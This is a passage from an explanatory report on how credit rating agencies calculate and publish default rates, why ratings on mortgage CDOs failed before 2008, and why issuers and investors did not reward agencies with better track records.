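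A default rate also depends on the period it covers. KBRA, a smaller US agency, uses data from 2011 to 2025 in its current default study, while S&P's data go back to 1981. KBRA's averages therefore leave out the defaults of 2008 and 2009, so a lower rate than S&P's for the same grade would not prove that KBRA's ratings were better.

### What GAO found in the 2009 filings

GAO found that the agencies calculated default rates in so many different ways that readers could not use the rates to compare agencies. Nine of the ten agencies reported corporate default rates, and nine reported rates for structured finance. In this table, a "simple" adjustment removes withdrawn ratings from the start, and a "year-by-year" adjustment removes each rating when it is withdrawn.

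| Method | Agencies, corporate | Agencies, structured finance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest cohort, unadjusted | 1 | 2 |
| Latest cohort, simple adjustment | 2 | 1 |
| Latest cohort, year-by-year adjustment | 2 | 1 |
| Average of many cohorts, simple adjustment | 2 | 2 |
| Grouped by first rating, unadjusted | 0 | 1 |
| Grouped by first rating, year-by-year adjustment | 1 | 1 |
| Method unclear | 1 | 1 |

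No more than two agencies used the same method in either the corporate or the structured finance market. Seven of the nine agencies adjusted their corporate default rates for withdrawals, but only five did so for structured finance. Even agencies that used the same method could differ in how they defined default and how often they formed cohorts.

Four agencies gave percentages without saying how many ratings were in each cohort. A default rate of 20% might mean one default among five borrowers or 10,000 among 50,000. One agency also left defaults out of its transition rates, so a reader could see how many A borrowers had been downgraded to BBB but not how many had gone straight to default.

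Of four agencies GAO asked, three kept tracking defaults after withdrawing a rating and included any they found in their statistics, and the fourth did not. One agency said that withdrawn ratings supplied about 20% of the defaults it reported for companies, financial institutions and insurers. If it had stopped tracking them, an unadjusted default rate of 5% would have become 4% with no change in its ratings. Agencies also had to publish separate files of rating histories, but these did not give outsiders enough information to recalculate the rates on a common basis.

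### When the cohort is too small

Cohort sizes are essential for judging the safest grades, where defaults are rare. If each of n borrowers has a probability p of defaulting, and the defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is called the 95% upper bound. After 300 borrowers and no defaults, the true probability could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 borrowers without a single default.

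The Egan-Jones filing for 2025 shows how far a small agency can be from that number. It covers 4,157 corporate ratings over one year, but only two of them were AAA at the start. The three-year AAA cohort had four members and the ten-year cohort had one. At these sizes 3/n is useless, but the exact formula still works. If no member of these cohorts defaulted, the upper bounds would be 78% for the one-year cohort, 53% for the three-year cohort and 95% for the ten-year cohort. An investor would learn almost nothing about what AAA means at Egan-Jones from a 0% default rate in any of them. The next grades, AA+, AA and AA-, had 221 companies in total. Even if none of those defaulted, the bound would be 1.3%, more than sixty times S&P's long-run average default rate for the same grades.

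These calculations understate how much data an agency needs, because real defaults cluster in bad years. Suppose borrowers in some grade never default in normal years, but one year in ten is bad and each borrower then has a 1% chance of defaulting. The average default rate is 0.1% a year. An agency that rates 300 such borrowers for ten years collects 3,000 cases, and if defaults were independent, it would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. The actual chance is 37%, mainly because the ten years may not include a bad one. Reducing it to 5% takes about 30 years, or 9,000 cases. Rating more borrowers each year would hardly help, because the agency would still see the same number of bad years.

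Schuermann and Hanson's stricter rule of thumb is that a cohort should be large enough to produce at least ten defaults. For a default rate of 0.1%, that means 10,000 cases, with each company counting once for every year it holds the grade. S&P's 22 years of US data had just over 10,000 such cases for BBB, and Schuermann and Hanson thought it would be a stretch to treat them as independent.

They also tested whether the data could distinguish neighbouring grades. They drew 10,000 random samples of company histories from the records and recalculated the default probabilities in each. The ranges for A+, A and A- overlapped almost completely, and in 32% of the samples BBB- had a lower default probability than BBB. The ranges for B+, B and B- were clearly separate, because those grades have many more defaults. So even two decades of S&P's records were not enough to confirm that the finer distinctions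 among investment-grade companies reflected different risks.

Agencies could report these margins of error beside their default rates. Cantor, Hamilton and Tennant explain in *Confidence intervals for corporate default rates* that cohort methods make this difficult because the observations are highly correlated. With monthly cohorts, a company that keeps the same rating for ten years appears in 120 of them, and those 120 observations are not independent.

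### The accuracy ratio

The agencies measure discrimination with the Gini ratio, also called the accuracy ratio. It compares every borrower that defaulted with every borrower that survived, one pair at a time. The ratio is the share of all pairs in which the defaulter had the lower grade, minus the share in which it had the higher grade. Pairs with equal grades count only toward the total number of pairs.

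For example, suppose two of ten borrowers default, one rated BBB and one rated B. Of the eight survivors, three are rated A, three BBB and two B. Pairing each defaulter with each survivor gives 16 pairs. The defaulter had the lower grade in nine pairs and the higher grade in two, and the other five are ties. The ratio is (9 − 2)/16, or 44%.

The ratio ignores calibration, so it can stay the same or even improve when default rates are too high for the grades. If an agency has 1,000 borrowers in each of three grades, A, BBB and B, and 1, 10 and 100 of them default respectively, its ratio is 62%. Renaming the grades AAA, AA and A would leave the ratio at 62%, even though a tenth of the borrowers now rated A had defaulted. If defaults then doubled in every grade, to 2, 20 and 200, the ratio would rise to 64%, because fewer survivors would share the lowest grade with the defaulters.

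The ratio also depends on how far ahead the ratings have to predict default. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), a study of financial companies since 1981, put it at 80.37% over one year but 59.74% over seven. Agencies often downgrade a borrower as its troubles become obvious, which raises the ratio over short periods. Of the 130 companies that had an S&P rating on 1 January 2024 and defaulted that year, 97, or 75%, were in the CCC and C grades on that date. Serino and Kraemer (2025), in *Default, Transition, and Recovery*, reported that 91.7% were rated CCC+ or below before they defaulted. A ratio based on the last rating before default would therefore look even better, but would be of little use to anyone who had bought the bonds a year earlier.

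### Legitimate choices and flattering ones

Many of these choices can reasonably be made either way. A bank that plans to hold a loan for exactly ten years needs the withdrawal-adjusted rate. An investor in a fixed list of companies, some of which will probably repay early, may prefer the unadjusted rate. The latest cohort reflects current conditions, while the long-run average shows what is typical. An agency does not mislead anyone if it picks one method, explains it and keeps to it in good years and bad.

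An agency can use the same methods to make its results look better by choosing between them after seeing the results, for instance by reporting a long-run average after a recession and the latest cohort after a boom. Other practices lower the published rate in any year, such as ignoring defaults that happen after a rating is withdrawn while still counting those borrowers in the denominator, or excluding distressed exchanges from the definition of default. Omitting cohort sizes does not change the rate, but it hides how few borrowers a 0% rate may be based on, and there is no obvious analytical reason to do it.

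There is little evidence that agencies chose methods to look better. GAO said the methods varied because the SEC had not told agencies how to calculate the figures. SEC staff said they had written the rules under tight deadlines and expected to refine them later. In the corporate filings, seven of nine agencies used an adjustment that usually raises the default rate, which is evidence against a shared effort to look better. Moody's normally publishes the higher, adjusted rate and has explained why at length.

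A filing shows which method an agency used but not why. The three unadjusted structured finance rates, for example, could reflect habit, convenience or a preference for lower numbers. S&P and Moody's had opposed standard measures in 2007, so the idea of letting agencies choose their methods did not come entirely from the SEC.

Readers could redo the calculation instead of guessing at motives if they had the size of each cohort, the defaults among rated borrowers, the number and timing of withdrawals, and the defaults that followed withdrawal. Egan-Jones provides some of this information by separating ratings that ended because the borrower paid off its debt from those withdrawn for other reasons. According to GAO, the SEC did not give agencies specific instructions for calculating their rates until August 2014, seven years after it first required them to publish the rates.

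## Why the track record gave no warning about mortgage securities

At the start of 2007, default rates for mortgage securities would not have looked alarming under any method of calculation, because very few highly rated ones had defaulted. Downgrades, which usually come before defaults, were also rare. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, Moody's downgraded 1.2% of the structured finance tranches it rated in 2006, compared with 13.9% of the corporate bonds.

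In 2007 Moody's downgraded 7.2% of the tranches, by an average of 4.7 notches. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A+ to A. By 22 September 2008 it had made another 36,880 downgrades, averaging 5.6 notches. Corporate downgrades had been much smaller, even in bad times. In 2002 Moody's downgraded 30% of the corporate bonds it rated, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. Nearly two-thirds of the structured finance downgrades in 2007 and 2008 involved securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans.

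The rating agencies' good long-run record was real, but it came from rating companies. The agencies used it to grade mortgage securities, which involved a different kind of borrower and failed in a different way.

### A short record from good years

Issuers sold 9,353 new structured finance tranches in 2000 and 47,055 in 2006. As a result, much of the market was too new to have a track record. The worst failures were in an even newer product, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts. Some CDOs pool corporate loans, while mortgage CDOs pool tranches of asset-backed securities, most of them mortgage bonds. Mortgage CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion in write-downs that financial institutions had announced by February 2009.

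The first CDOs of asset-backed securities appeared in 1999 and held a mixture of debts, including some backed by aircraft, mutual fund fees and factory-built homes. From 2003 they held mainly subprime mortgage bonds, which are backed by loans to people with poor credit, and tranches of other CDOs. In a sample of more than 500 issued between 2005 and 2007, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities backed by home loans made up 70% of the assets on average, and tranches of other CDOs another 19%. The early results therefore came from a different product, although it had the same name.

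MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that about 30% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2005 had suffered an "event of default" by 2009. This usually means the pool has become worth less than the face value of the CDO's top tranches. The share was over 40% for deals from the first half of 2006, over 70% for the second half and over 80% for 2007. Deals from 2001 to 2003 had done much better. They were the most recent deals with a full three-year record when compulsory disclosure began.

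The mortgage data also came from good years. House prices had fallen sharply in some regions, but the United States had not had a large nationwide fall since the Great Depression. One study of losses from 1995 to 2002 put the correlation between pairs of mortgage pools at only 0.06, where 0 means losses are unrelated and 1 means they move in step. Because prices did not fall nationally in those years, the data could not show how loans would behave if they did.

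Lenders were changing too, and three studies that MacKenzie cites found that they screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. Specialist investors had once examined the loans before buying the riskier tranches. But in 2005 and 2006 CDOs bought about 90% of new BBB tranches of subprime bonds, and their managers needed a steady supply. High ratings on CDOs may therefore have encouraged the bad lending that later ruined the CDOs. MacKenzie considers this plausible but unproven, since house prices and unemployment also drove the defaults. By the end of 2009, 16% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure and another 25% were behind on payments.

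### A scale borrowed from company debt

AAA ratings earned their reputation in the corporate bond market, where few companies receive them, but they became much more common in the CDO market. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that AAA ratings covered 11.6% of the corporate bonds issued between 1997 and 2007, by value, but 84.1% of rated CDO debt.

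The agencies also built corporate default rates into their calculations. S&P used a program called CDO Evaluator to work out how much of a CDO could be rated AAA, and the program required a probability of default for every bond in the pool. Too few asset-backed bonds had defaulted to provide reliable estimates, so S&P started with the probabilities for companies and scaled them to fit the limited data. The resulting probabilities made mortgage bonds look safer than companies with the same grade.

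S&P describes its grades as rankings with no stated probability, but its software needed probabilities to work, so the calibration of the grades can be tested directly. MacKenzie compared the software's assumptions in June 2006 with what happened to US subprime mortgage bonds issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Grade | Assumed three-year default rate | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
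| AA+ | 0.014% | 1.68% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| AA- | 0.053% | 12.03% |
| A+ | 0.061% | 20.96% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| A- | 0.118% | 36.65% |
| BBB+ | 0.340% | 48.73% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB- | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The program predicted about nine defaults for every 10,000 bonds graded A, but the actual rate was equivalent to 2,921. The default rate was 12 times what S&P had assumed for AAA bonds, and more than 300 times for each of the grades A+, A and A-. The predicted and actual rates do not cover exactly the same period, because the bonds were about 1.5 to 4.5 years old in July 2009, but that difference cannot explain errors of this size.

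Few of the AAA subprime bonds had defaulted, although the agencies had downgraded many of them. The AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, which were built largely from the bonds in the lower rows of this table, fared far worse.

### Counting diversification twice

Suppose a CDO buys the BBB tranches of 100 mortgage pools. Each tranche is a thin slice near the bottom of its pool, so a moderate rise in mortgage defaults can wipe it out. A few independent failures will hurt only the CDO's junior investors. But if all the tranches fail together, the senior investors lose money too, however many tranches the CDO holds.

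The agencies represented this risk with a correlation. S&P assumed 0.3 between bonds backed by the same type of lending, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. Moody's used a similar number. Fitch used up to 0.55, but its model worked differently and may have been no stricter in practice.

Vasicek's model, the simplest of the type the agencies used, shows how much depended on this number. Each bond has a score and defaults if the score falls below a cutoff. The score combines a factor that affects every bond, such as the national housing market, with the bond's own luck. The correlation ρ sets the weight of the shared factor. In a large pool of identical bonds, the chance that more than a share x of them default is

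P = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

where p is the probability that any one bond defaults, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

S&P assumed a default rate of 0.488% for BBB bonds. Suppose a senior tranche of a pool of these bonds loses money only if more than 30% of them default and pay nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of a loss is 0.0045%, which is within S&P's assumption for AAA. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.43%, so pooling has made the senior tranche only slightly safer than the bonds themselves.

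A few specialists at one agency did estimate the correlation between BBB tranches in about 2006, out of what one of them described to MacKenzie as "intellectual curiosity". They simulated losses on the underlying mortgages, recorded which tranches failed together, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up because grading mortgage CDOs was not their job and they thought their method was simplistic.

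The correlation was so high because the mortgage pools were already diversified. Each contained loans from many parts of the country, so local problems largely cancelled out and the main remaining danger was a national fall in house prices. Combining 100 such pools does not remove that danger. But at each agency, one department graded the mortgage bonds and another graded the CDOs, taking the bond grades as given. As a result, the agencies gave credit for diversification twice.

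MacKenzie argues that both the fees and this division of labour mattered. When a CDO held tranches of other CDOs backed by company debt, a single department handled both layers and analysed the underlying companies. Those deals were less profitable to put together and never became as common.

S&P's choice of a 0.3 correlation in 2001 was not obviously reckless, because mortgage bonds were then only part of a typical pool and 0.3 was well above the 0.06 in the historical data. The choice became dangerous as the pools filled with subprime bonds. One person in the industry told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would by then have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds unprofitable to create.

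### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

Even these optimistic models did not justify all the AAA grades. Griffin and Tang obtained records from one of the three largest agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007. For each deal, the agency's model estimated a loss that the pool had almost no chance of exceeding. If that loss was 37%, the model supported a AAA tranche of up to 63% of the pool.

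Griffin and Tang compared that limit with the tranche the agency graded AAA. On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of the deal, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5% of it. The AAA tranche exceeded the model's limit in 84% of the deals. Results from their own simple simulation had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the agency's model, so the model was fairly conventional.

The weakest deals received the largest increases over the model's limits. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest limits, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest limits, the average increase was close to zero. Investors therefore saw AAA tranches of similar size on deals with very different model limits.

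Agencies say that a grade also reflects factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the increases. Deals with larger increases also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, even after allowing for the type of CDO and the year of issue, whereas they should have held up better if the increases had reflected real strengths. Some unmeasured factor could still account for part of the pattern.

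Comparing types of CDO gives a different picture.

| What the CDO held | Number of deals | AAA share above the model's limit | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 393 | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | 373 | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Bonds | 96 | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

Mortgage CDOs had the smallest increases and the most downgrades, so the increases cannot be the main reason that mortgage CDOs did so much worse than the rest, although they did make individual deals riskier. The models' assumptions about mortgage defaults and how closely they would move together probably contributed more.

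Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had published a maximum default probability for each grade but used a looser figure in its model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA notes met only the AA standard, and just over 1% met the AAA standard. From about 1 April, most new deals complied, but the agency kept monitoring older deals under the looser figure. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. The looser standard added only about 2.7 percentage points of AAA, much less than the increases beyond the model.

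They estimated that without either practice, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth 20.1% less, a difference of $86 billion across the 916 deals. This estimate is rough because it depends on their simulation and on prices at the time.

Standards may also have slipped for the mortgage bonds themselves. MacKenzie cites a study which found that, for loans of similar quality, the share of a deal graded below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, from roughly 24% to 19% in a typical deal. He doubts that such a modest change could explain default rates up to 300 times higher than S&P assumed.

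### What official investigations found

SEC staff examined the large agencies, reviewing more than two million emails, and published their findings in July 2008. Griffin and Tang considered the evidence of mishandling in those emails mostly limited to a few embarrassing messages. In one, an analyst worried that a model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress that October that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

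The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released more emails in April 2010 and its full report a year later. MacKenzie thought the emails suggested pressure to protect market share and some internal doubt about the ratings. The Consumer Federation of America's *Request for Re-Proposal Relating to Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) cites the SEC and Senate reports as evidence that agencies ignored their own procedures when a better rating would win more business.

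The Consumer Federation of America also summarises the civil fraud complaint that the Justice Department filed against S&P in February 2013. The complaint made allegations about two models. The first, LEVELS, estimated losses on mortgage pools. According to the complaint, S&P executives knew that a version based on more loans and more recent data was more accurate, but held it back because it would have required issuers to set aside more protection against losses. One analyst wrote that the update could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to adjust the results "to preserve market share".

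The other model was CDO Evaluator. By about 2003, according to the complaint, S&P's analysts had recognised that the model's default assumptions did not match the historical data. Executives wanted new assumptions that would not lose S&P business, and one of them drew up his own table of default rates, which the analysts considered indefensible. S&P never used that table, partly because it did not produce the desired market share.

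S&P planned to release an updated program, E3, in July 2005, but delayed it after banks said that competitors' models were more generous. It then developed a more lenient version called E3 Low. For CDOs built on credit derivatives, analysts were told, "If the transaction fails E3, then use E3Low." If the allegations are right, S&P's historical data did contain a warning about its assumptions, and commercial pressure delayed the company's response.

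S&P settled the case in 2015. Mandel (2020) defends the industry in *Credit Rating Agencies: Sending A Clear Signal*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. He points out that the case ended without a finding of fraud, and says the settlement concerned a small number of incidents in which S&P had not followed its procedures. But S&P also agreed to a statement of facts acknowledging that the likely effect on its business with issuers had influenced how it tested and introduced updates to the CDO model. That admission supports the central claim about CDO Evaluator, though not every allegation in the complaint.

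### Rating shopping

An issuer that pays for its own grade can ask several agencies what they would give and hire the most generous, a practice called rating shopping. It can inflate grades even if every agency is honest, because investors see only the opinions that the issuer chose to buy. It also puts pressure on the stricter agencies to relax their standards. In one memo quoted in the complaint, an S&P analyst reported losing a deal because S&P had demanded at least 10% more protection against losses than Moody's.

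Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches by comparing their grades at issue with those in January 2008. If issuers had shopped, tranches with a single grade should have done worst, because a second agency might have disagreed. Among tranches of the same type and year, those with a single grade were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and among tranches that began at AAA the difference was 13.8 points. Across all types and years, agencies had downgraded a smaller share of the tranches with one grade (12.8%) than of those with three (21.8%), because riskier types of security tended to have more grades.

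S&P had rated 70% of the tranches that had only one rating, and tranches rated only by S&P were the most likely to be downgraded. This pattern disappeared among the AAA tranches.

Only about 6% of the tranches had a single grade, so shopping of this kind cannot explain most of the collapse. An issuer that needs two grades can still shop among three agencies, which this test would miss. Griffin and Tang found no clear benefit from multiple grades in their own sample once they allowed for the year of issue. A second opinion is also worth less when both agencies make the same mistake. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to 70% of the tranches both rated, but both had assumed a correlation of about 0.3 for mortgage bonds.

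### Did higher grades still default less often?

Mandel defends the agencies by arguing that their grades still ranked securities correctly. He combined S&P's and Moody's records for mortgage bonds and CDOs, and found that those with higher grades in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years. He says nobody can predict how deep a recession will be, so it is reasonable to expect agencies to judge only relative risk within a sector.

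MacKenzie's figures for subprime bonds support the claim about ranking. The default rate rises at every step from AAA to BBB-, so the ratings still discriminated between safer and riskier bonds. They were poorly calibrated, however, because the default rate at every step was far above what S&P had assumed.

The defence works only within a single market. *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) used Moody's data from 1980 to 2010 to test whether a letter rating meant the same thing for different kinds of debt. The study, published in the Review of Finance, reports these results. An accuracy ratio of 0.40 is the same as 40%.

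| Type of debt | Default rate for grade A | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| US cities and states | 0% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0% | 0.36 |
| Financial institutions | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

A structured finance security graded A was more than 50 times as likely to default as a company graded A. Grades also ranked default risk less accurately in structured finance than among companies, although they ordered subprime bonds well. One likely reason is that structured finance combines very different products. None of its public finance tranches defaulted, while many mortgage bonds and CDOs with the same grades did.

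The ratings look even worse when different grades are compared across markets. In Moody's ten-year averages, which the Consumer Federation of America took from the agency's regulatory filing for 2012, 21.15% of AAA structured finance defaulted, compared with under 4% of companies rated Baa1, seven notches lower. An investor who used these grades to choose between a mortgage security and a corporate bond would have ranked their risks in the wrong order.

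The agencies had encouraged investors to compare ratings across sectors. S&P's president told Congress in 2011 that the agency had "always had one scale" and tried to apply it consistently to every type of debt. A Moody's executive told the SEC that investors around the world used ratings to compare risk across industries and asset classes. These statements are hard to reconcile with the defence that a grade ranks securities only within their own sector.

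Cornaggia and colleagues attribute the differences to the agencies' incentives and to differences in the underlying risks. The most generous grades went to the types of debt that earned the agencies the most. In 2005, structured finance brought in two and a half times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds. The difficulty of grading complicated debt does not explain the inflated grades by itself. City and government accounts are also hard to compare, but grades on their debt were, if anything, too harsh.

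The structured finance figures depend heavily on one housing crash, so they do not measure the normal risk of an A grade. But Cornaggia and colleagues still found differences between types of debt after accounting for the date of issue, and they found smaller differences outside the crisis years.

### Inflated grades or falsified statistics?

None of these studies or investigations shows that an agency falsified its published default rates. The evidence about oversized AAA tranches, lenient models and rating shopping concerns the grades themselves, and a default rate cannot show that a grade is too high until borrowers start to default.

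Griffin and Tang found that the agency published one default standard and applied a looser one, which comes closer to manipulation of published information. Anyone who relied on the published criteria was misled. But the standard was a rule for assigning grades, and breaking it did not change the count of past defaults.

The Justice Department's lawsuit alleged that the executive responsible for monitoring S&P's existing mortgage ratings regularly complained that colleagues were preventing her from downgrading subprime bonds because they feared losing business. If S&P delayed downgrades that it knew were due, its published downgrade rate would have been too low, even if it had counted every downgrade correctly.

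The clearest early evidence of inflated grades was in the agencies' own files. Griffin and Tang used the first monitoring report on each CDO to measure the gap between the model's result and the grade the agency assigned, so they did not need any of the securities to have defaulted.

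## Why investors and issuers did not act on the record

Most of the mortgage securities that failed had little default history. Corporate ratings had decades of it, so they are a better test of whether customers use a published record.

The SEC expected investors and borrowers to see how each agency's ratings had turned out, compare the agencies, and give more work to the accurate ones. Agencies that lost work would then improve, and the others would stay careful for fear of losing it. The SEC also hoped that small agencies would use good records to win clients from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. If any of these steps fails, publication achieves little even when the figures are correct.

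### Seeing the record and comparing agencies

Bai (2010), in *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies*, found a way to test whether agencies' records affected the choice of agency, even though compulsory disclosure was still new. Bloomberg, the financial data company, had collected and sold rating histories since the 1990s. Almost every financial institution subscribed and could download the data into a spreadsheet. These institutions also advised bond issuers, so issuers had indirect access to the records years before the SEC required publication. If the records affected their choice, the effect should be visible between 2000 and 2009.

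Professionals could therefore get the record, but comparing agencies took more work, even after the SEC added to its requirements in 2009. Agencies had to publish the histories of a random tenth of the ratings that issuers had paid for, and Moody's file alone had 463,061 rows. Agencies also categorised companies differently. A.M. Best, which specialises in insurers, listed the insurance company Unum as a corporate issuer, while S&P listed it under insurance. No agency gave the borrower's country. Moody's described companies graded C as "typically" in default, so a reader had to search the news to find out whether a particular one had defaulted.

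Bai argued that people faced with data like this fall back on brand names, and cited consumer research showing that a simpler format can change their choices. In one experiment, shoppers saved an average of 2% when a store showed unit prices in an ordered list instead of on separate tags. In another, a numerical quality index led consumers to prefer better products over more familiar ones. Small investors also moved money in response to Morningstar's star ratings for mutual funds, but nobody published an equivalent for rating agencies.

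But a bank choosing an agency for a billion-dollar bond issue, unlike a supermarket shopper, can pay an analyst to sort the data. Bai did it with three research assistants, so a large institution could have too if it had a reason to.

### Better records did not bring more business

Bai studied seven agencies' long-term ratings of industrial companies, financial institutions and insurers. The agencies used similar methods in these markets, so issuers were unlikely to have chosen an agency for its method. Bai left out two agencies that charged subscribers, because the study was about which agencies issuers chose to pay.

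Four ratios measured performance, and high values counted as poor. The default ratio was defaults divided by the number of ratings the agency had assigned. The "fallen angels" ratio was the share of investment-grade ratings that dropped to junk or default. The other two measured all rating changes, and changes of three or more notches within a year. The table gives three of the ratios for industrial companies, as averages of the yearly figures. DBRS is Canadian, and JCR and R&I are Japanese.

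| Agency | Share of new ratings, 2000–2009 | Default ratio | Fallen angels | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 42.7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Moody's | 31.1% | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| Fitch | 16.9% | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| JCR | 3.5% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| R&I | 3.0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| DBRS | 2.8% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The two agencies with the most business had the highest default ratios. For industrial companies, the correlation between an agency's default ratios and the number of new ratings it sold the following year was positive on every measure, ranging from 0.34 to 0.68. For financial institutions, it was positive on most measures. These correlations would have been negative if good records had attracted clients. Among insurers, there was almost no significant correlation. A.M. Best led that market with 40.6% of new ratings and changed its ratings less often than its competitors.

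A correlation like this might only mean that large agencies stay large, so Bai used a regression to separate past performance from past size:

share this year = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈ + c × share over the previous three years

The x terms are the four performance ratios, each measured over one year and over three. Across 154 yearly observations, c, the coefficient on past share, was 0.85, so an agency whose past share was ten percentage points higher had a current share 8.5 points higher, other things equal. None of the eight performance ratios was significant at the 5% level. The one-year ratio of large changes came closest, but it had the wrong sign, since less stable ratings went with more business.

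Agencies may also win clients at home because of location or language, so Bai repeated the regression without borrowers from each agency's home region. Past share was again the dominant predictor. The one-year default ratio was now significant, but it also had the wrong sign. Bai also found no advantage for good performers after replacing the ratios with a simple ranking of the agencies.

Finally, Bai compared the three years before the 2006 Act with the three years after it, when the mortgage crisis had made the agencies' failures widely known. In industrial ratings, the combined share of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rose from 88.3% to 94.1%, and DBRS fell from 4.4% to 0.3%. Bai's tests found no statistically significant shift in any of the three markets. In a regression limited to 2007–2009, no performance measure mattered, but that regression had only 48 observations. Because agencies did not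 publish their rating histories until 2009, it also tests the effect of bad publicity more than that of the SEC's rules.

### What else could explain Bai's results

The ratios are a poor measure of accuracy because Bai did not adjust them for the mix of grades. An agency that rates many junk bonds will have a high default ratio however good its judgement is. For example, two agencies' BBB and B borrowers might default at exactly S&P's long-run averages of 0.28% and 7.28% a year. If 90% of the first agency's ratings were BBB and 10% were B, about 1% of its borrowers would default each year. If the second agency's ratings were split evenly, 3.8% would. The second agency would look almost four times worse, even though each grade carries the same default risk at both.

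The denominator also skews comparisons between agencies. S&P's average for all rating changes was 1.23 per rating assigned. Transition matrices show that most ratings don't change within a year, so the denominator must be mainly new ratings. An old agency with a large stock of existing ratings would then look worse than a young one. A rating change also isn't necessarily a fault, since an agency that reacts quickly to bad news will make more of them.

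JCR and R&I are also hard to compare with the other agencies because all the companies in their samples were Japanese. Their low default ratios may reflect the Japanese economy or Japanese banks' treatment of struggling clients. Excluding home borrowers does not solve this, because it leaves the two agencies with good records and no market share, which pushes the results towards the pattern Bai found. DBRS is a fairer comparison because it had offices in New York and Chicago and wanted more American business, but it is only one agency.

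Bai could not observe fees and had to assume they were competitive. Past market share may also be partly a reward for accuracy, if the large agencies earned their position with good ratings decades earlier.

Given these weaknesses, Bai's study is good evidence that business did not follow the published figures, but weaker evidence that clients ignored real differences in quality. The raw ratios favored the smaller agencies, and clients did not move to them. But clients who adjusted properly for the mix of grades might have found little difference between the agencies and had no reason to move.

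### The regulatory licence

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that rating agencies were selling what he called a regulatory licence. When the law attaches privileges to a grade, a buyer needs the grade to get the privilege, even if the grade contains no information. Accuracy might therefore hardly matter to sales. On the conventional view, by contrast, investors listen to an agency because it has earned their trust, and the agency protects that trust because its income depends on it.

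Regulations tied banks' capital to ratings and also barred savings institutions from owning bonds graded below investment grade, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* explains. Suppose a careful agency grades a bond BB+, just below investment grade, and a careless one grades it BBB-, the lowest investment grade. A savings institution may buy the bond only with the careless agency's grade, so the issuer has a strong reason to pay for that one. A bad default record would not change this unless a regulator withdrew the agency's privileges, which the Basel benchmarks allowed supervisors to do in part.

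In Senate testimony, the economist White (2009) said that regulation had given the agencies' judgements "the force of law". The SEC's recognition system also kept out competitors, and at the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch were recognised as NRSROs. An investor who distrusted all three could not get a rating that counted for regulatory purposes from any other agency.

Partnoy later compared Moody's finances with those of financial publishers, reasoning that they should look similar if both businesses sold information. In a 2006 blog post, *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, Varma agreed that regulators should stop using ratings altogether. But Varma expected errors in CDO ratings to be temporary, because Moody's and S&P were competing to build better models. Both agencies' models failed within two years, and issuers had been choosing between the agencies partly based on which was more lenient.

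The licence argument does not fully explain the market. DBRS became an NRSRO in February 2003, which gave its grades the same standing under the SEC's rules as its rivals', yet it remained tiny outside Canada. Private contracts and investment fund guidelines also create demand for grades independently of regulation. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), for example, studies $900 billion of loans whose interest rates depend only on the borrower's credit rating.

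Habit and self-protection probably explain part of why investors and issuers did not act on the record. Bai points out that investors expected ratings from familiar agencies, and that no law required a company to choose an agency on merit. A finance director doesn't have to explain hiring Moody's, but may have to justify hiring an unknown agency to every buyer of the bond, with no official ranking to cite.

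### Investors who looked past the grade

Investors who could not change the agency could still refuse to pay full price for the bonds. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) tested whether they did so in the mortgage market. Large issuers brought the agencies more business, so the agencies had more reason to rate them generously. If investors suspected this, they would demand a higher yield on a large issuer's bonds than on a small issuer's bonds with the same grade.

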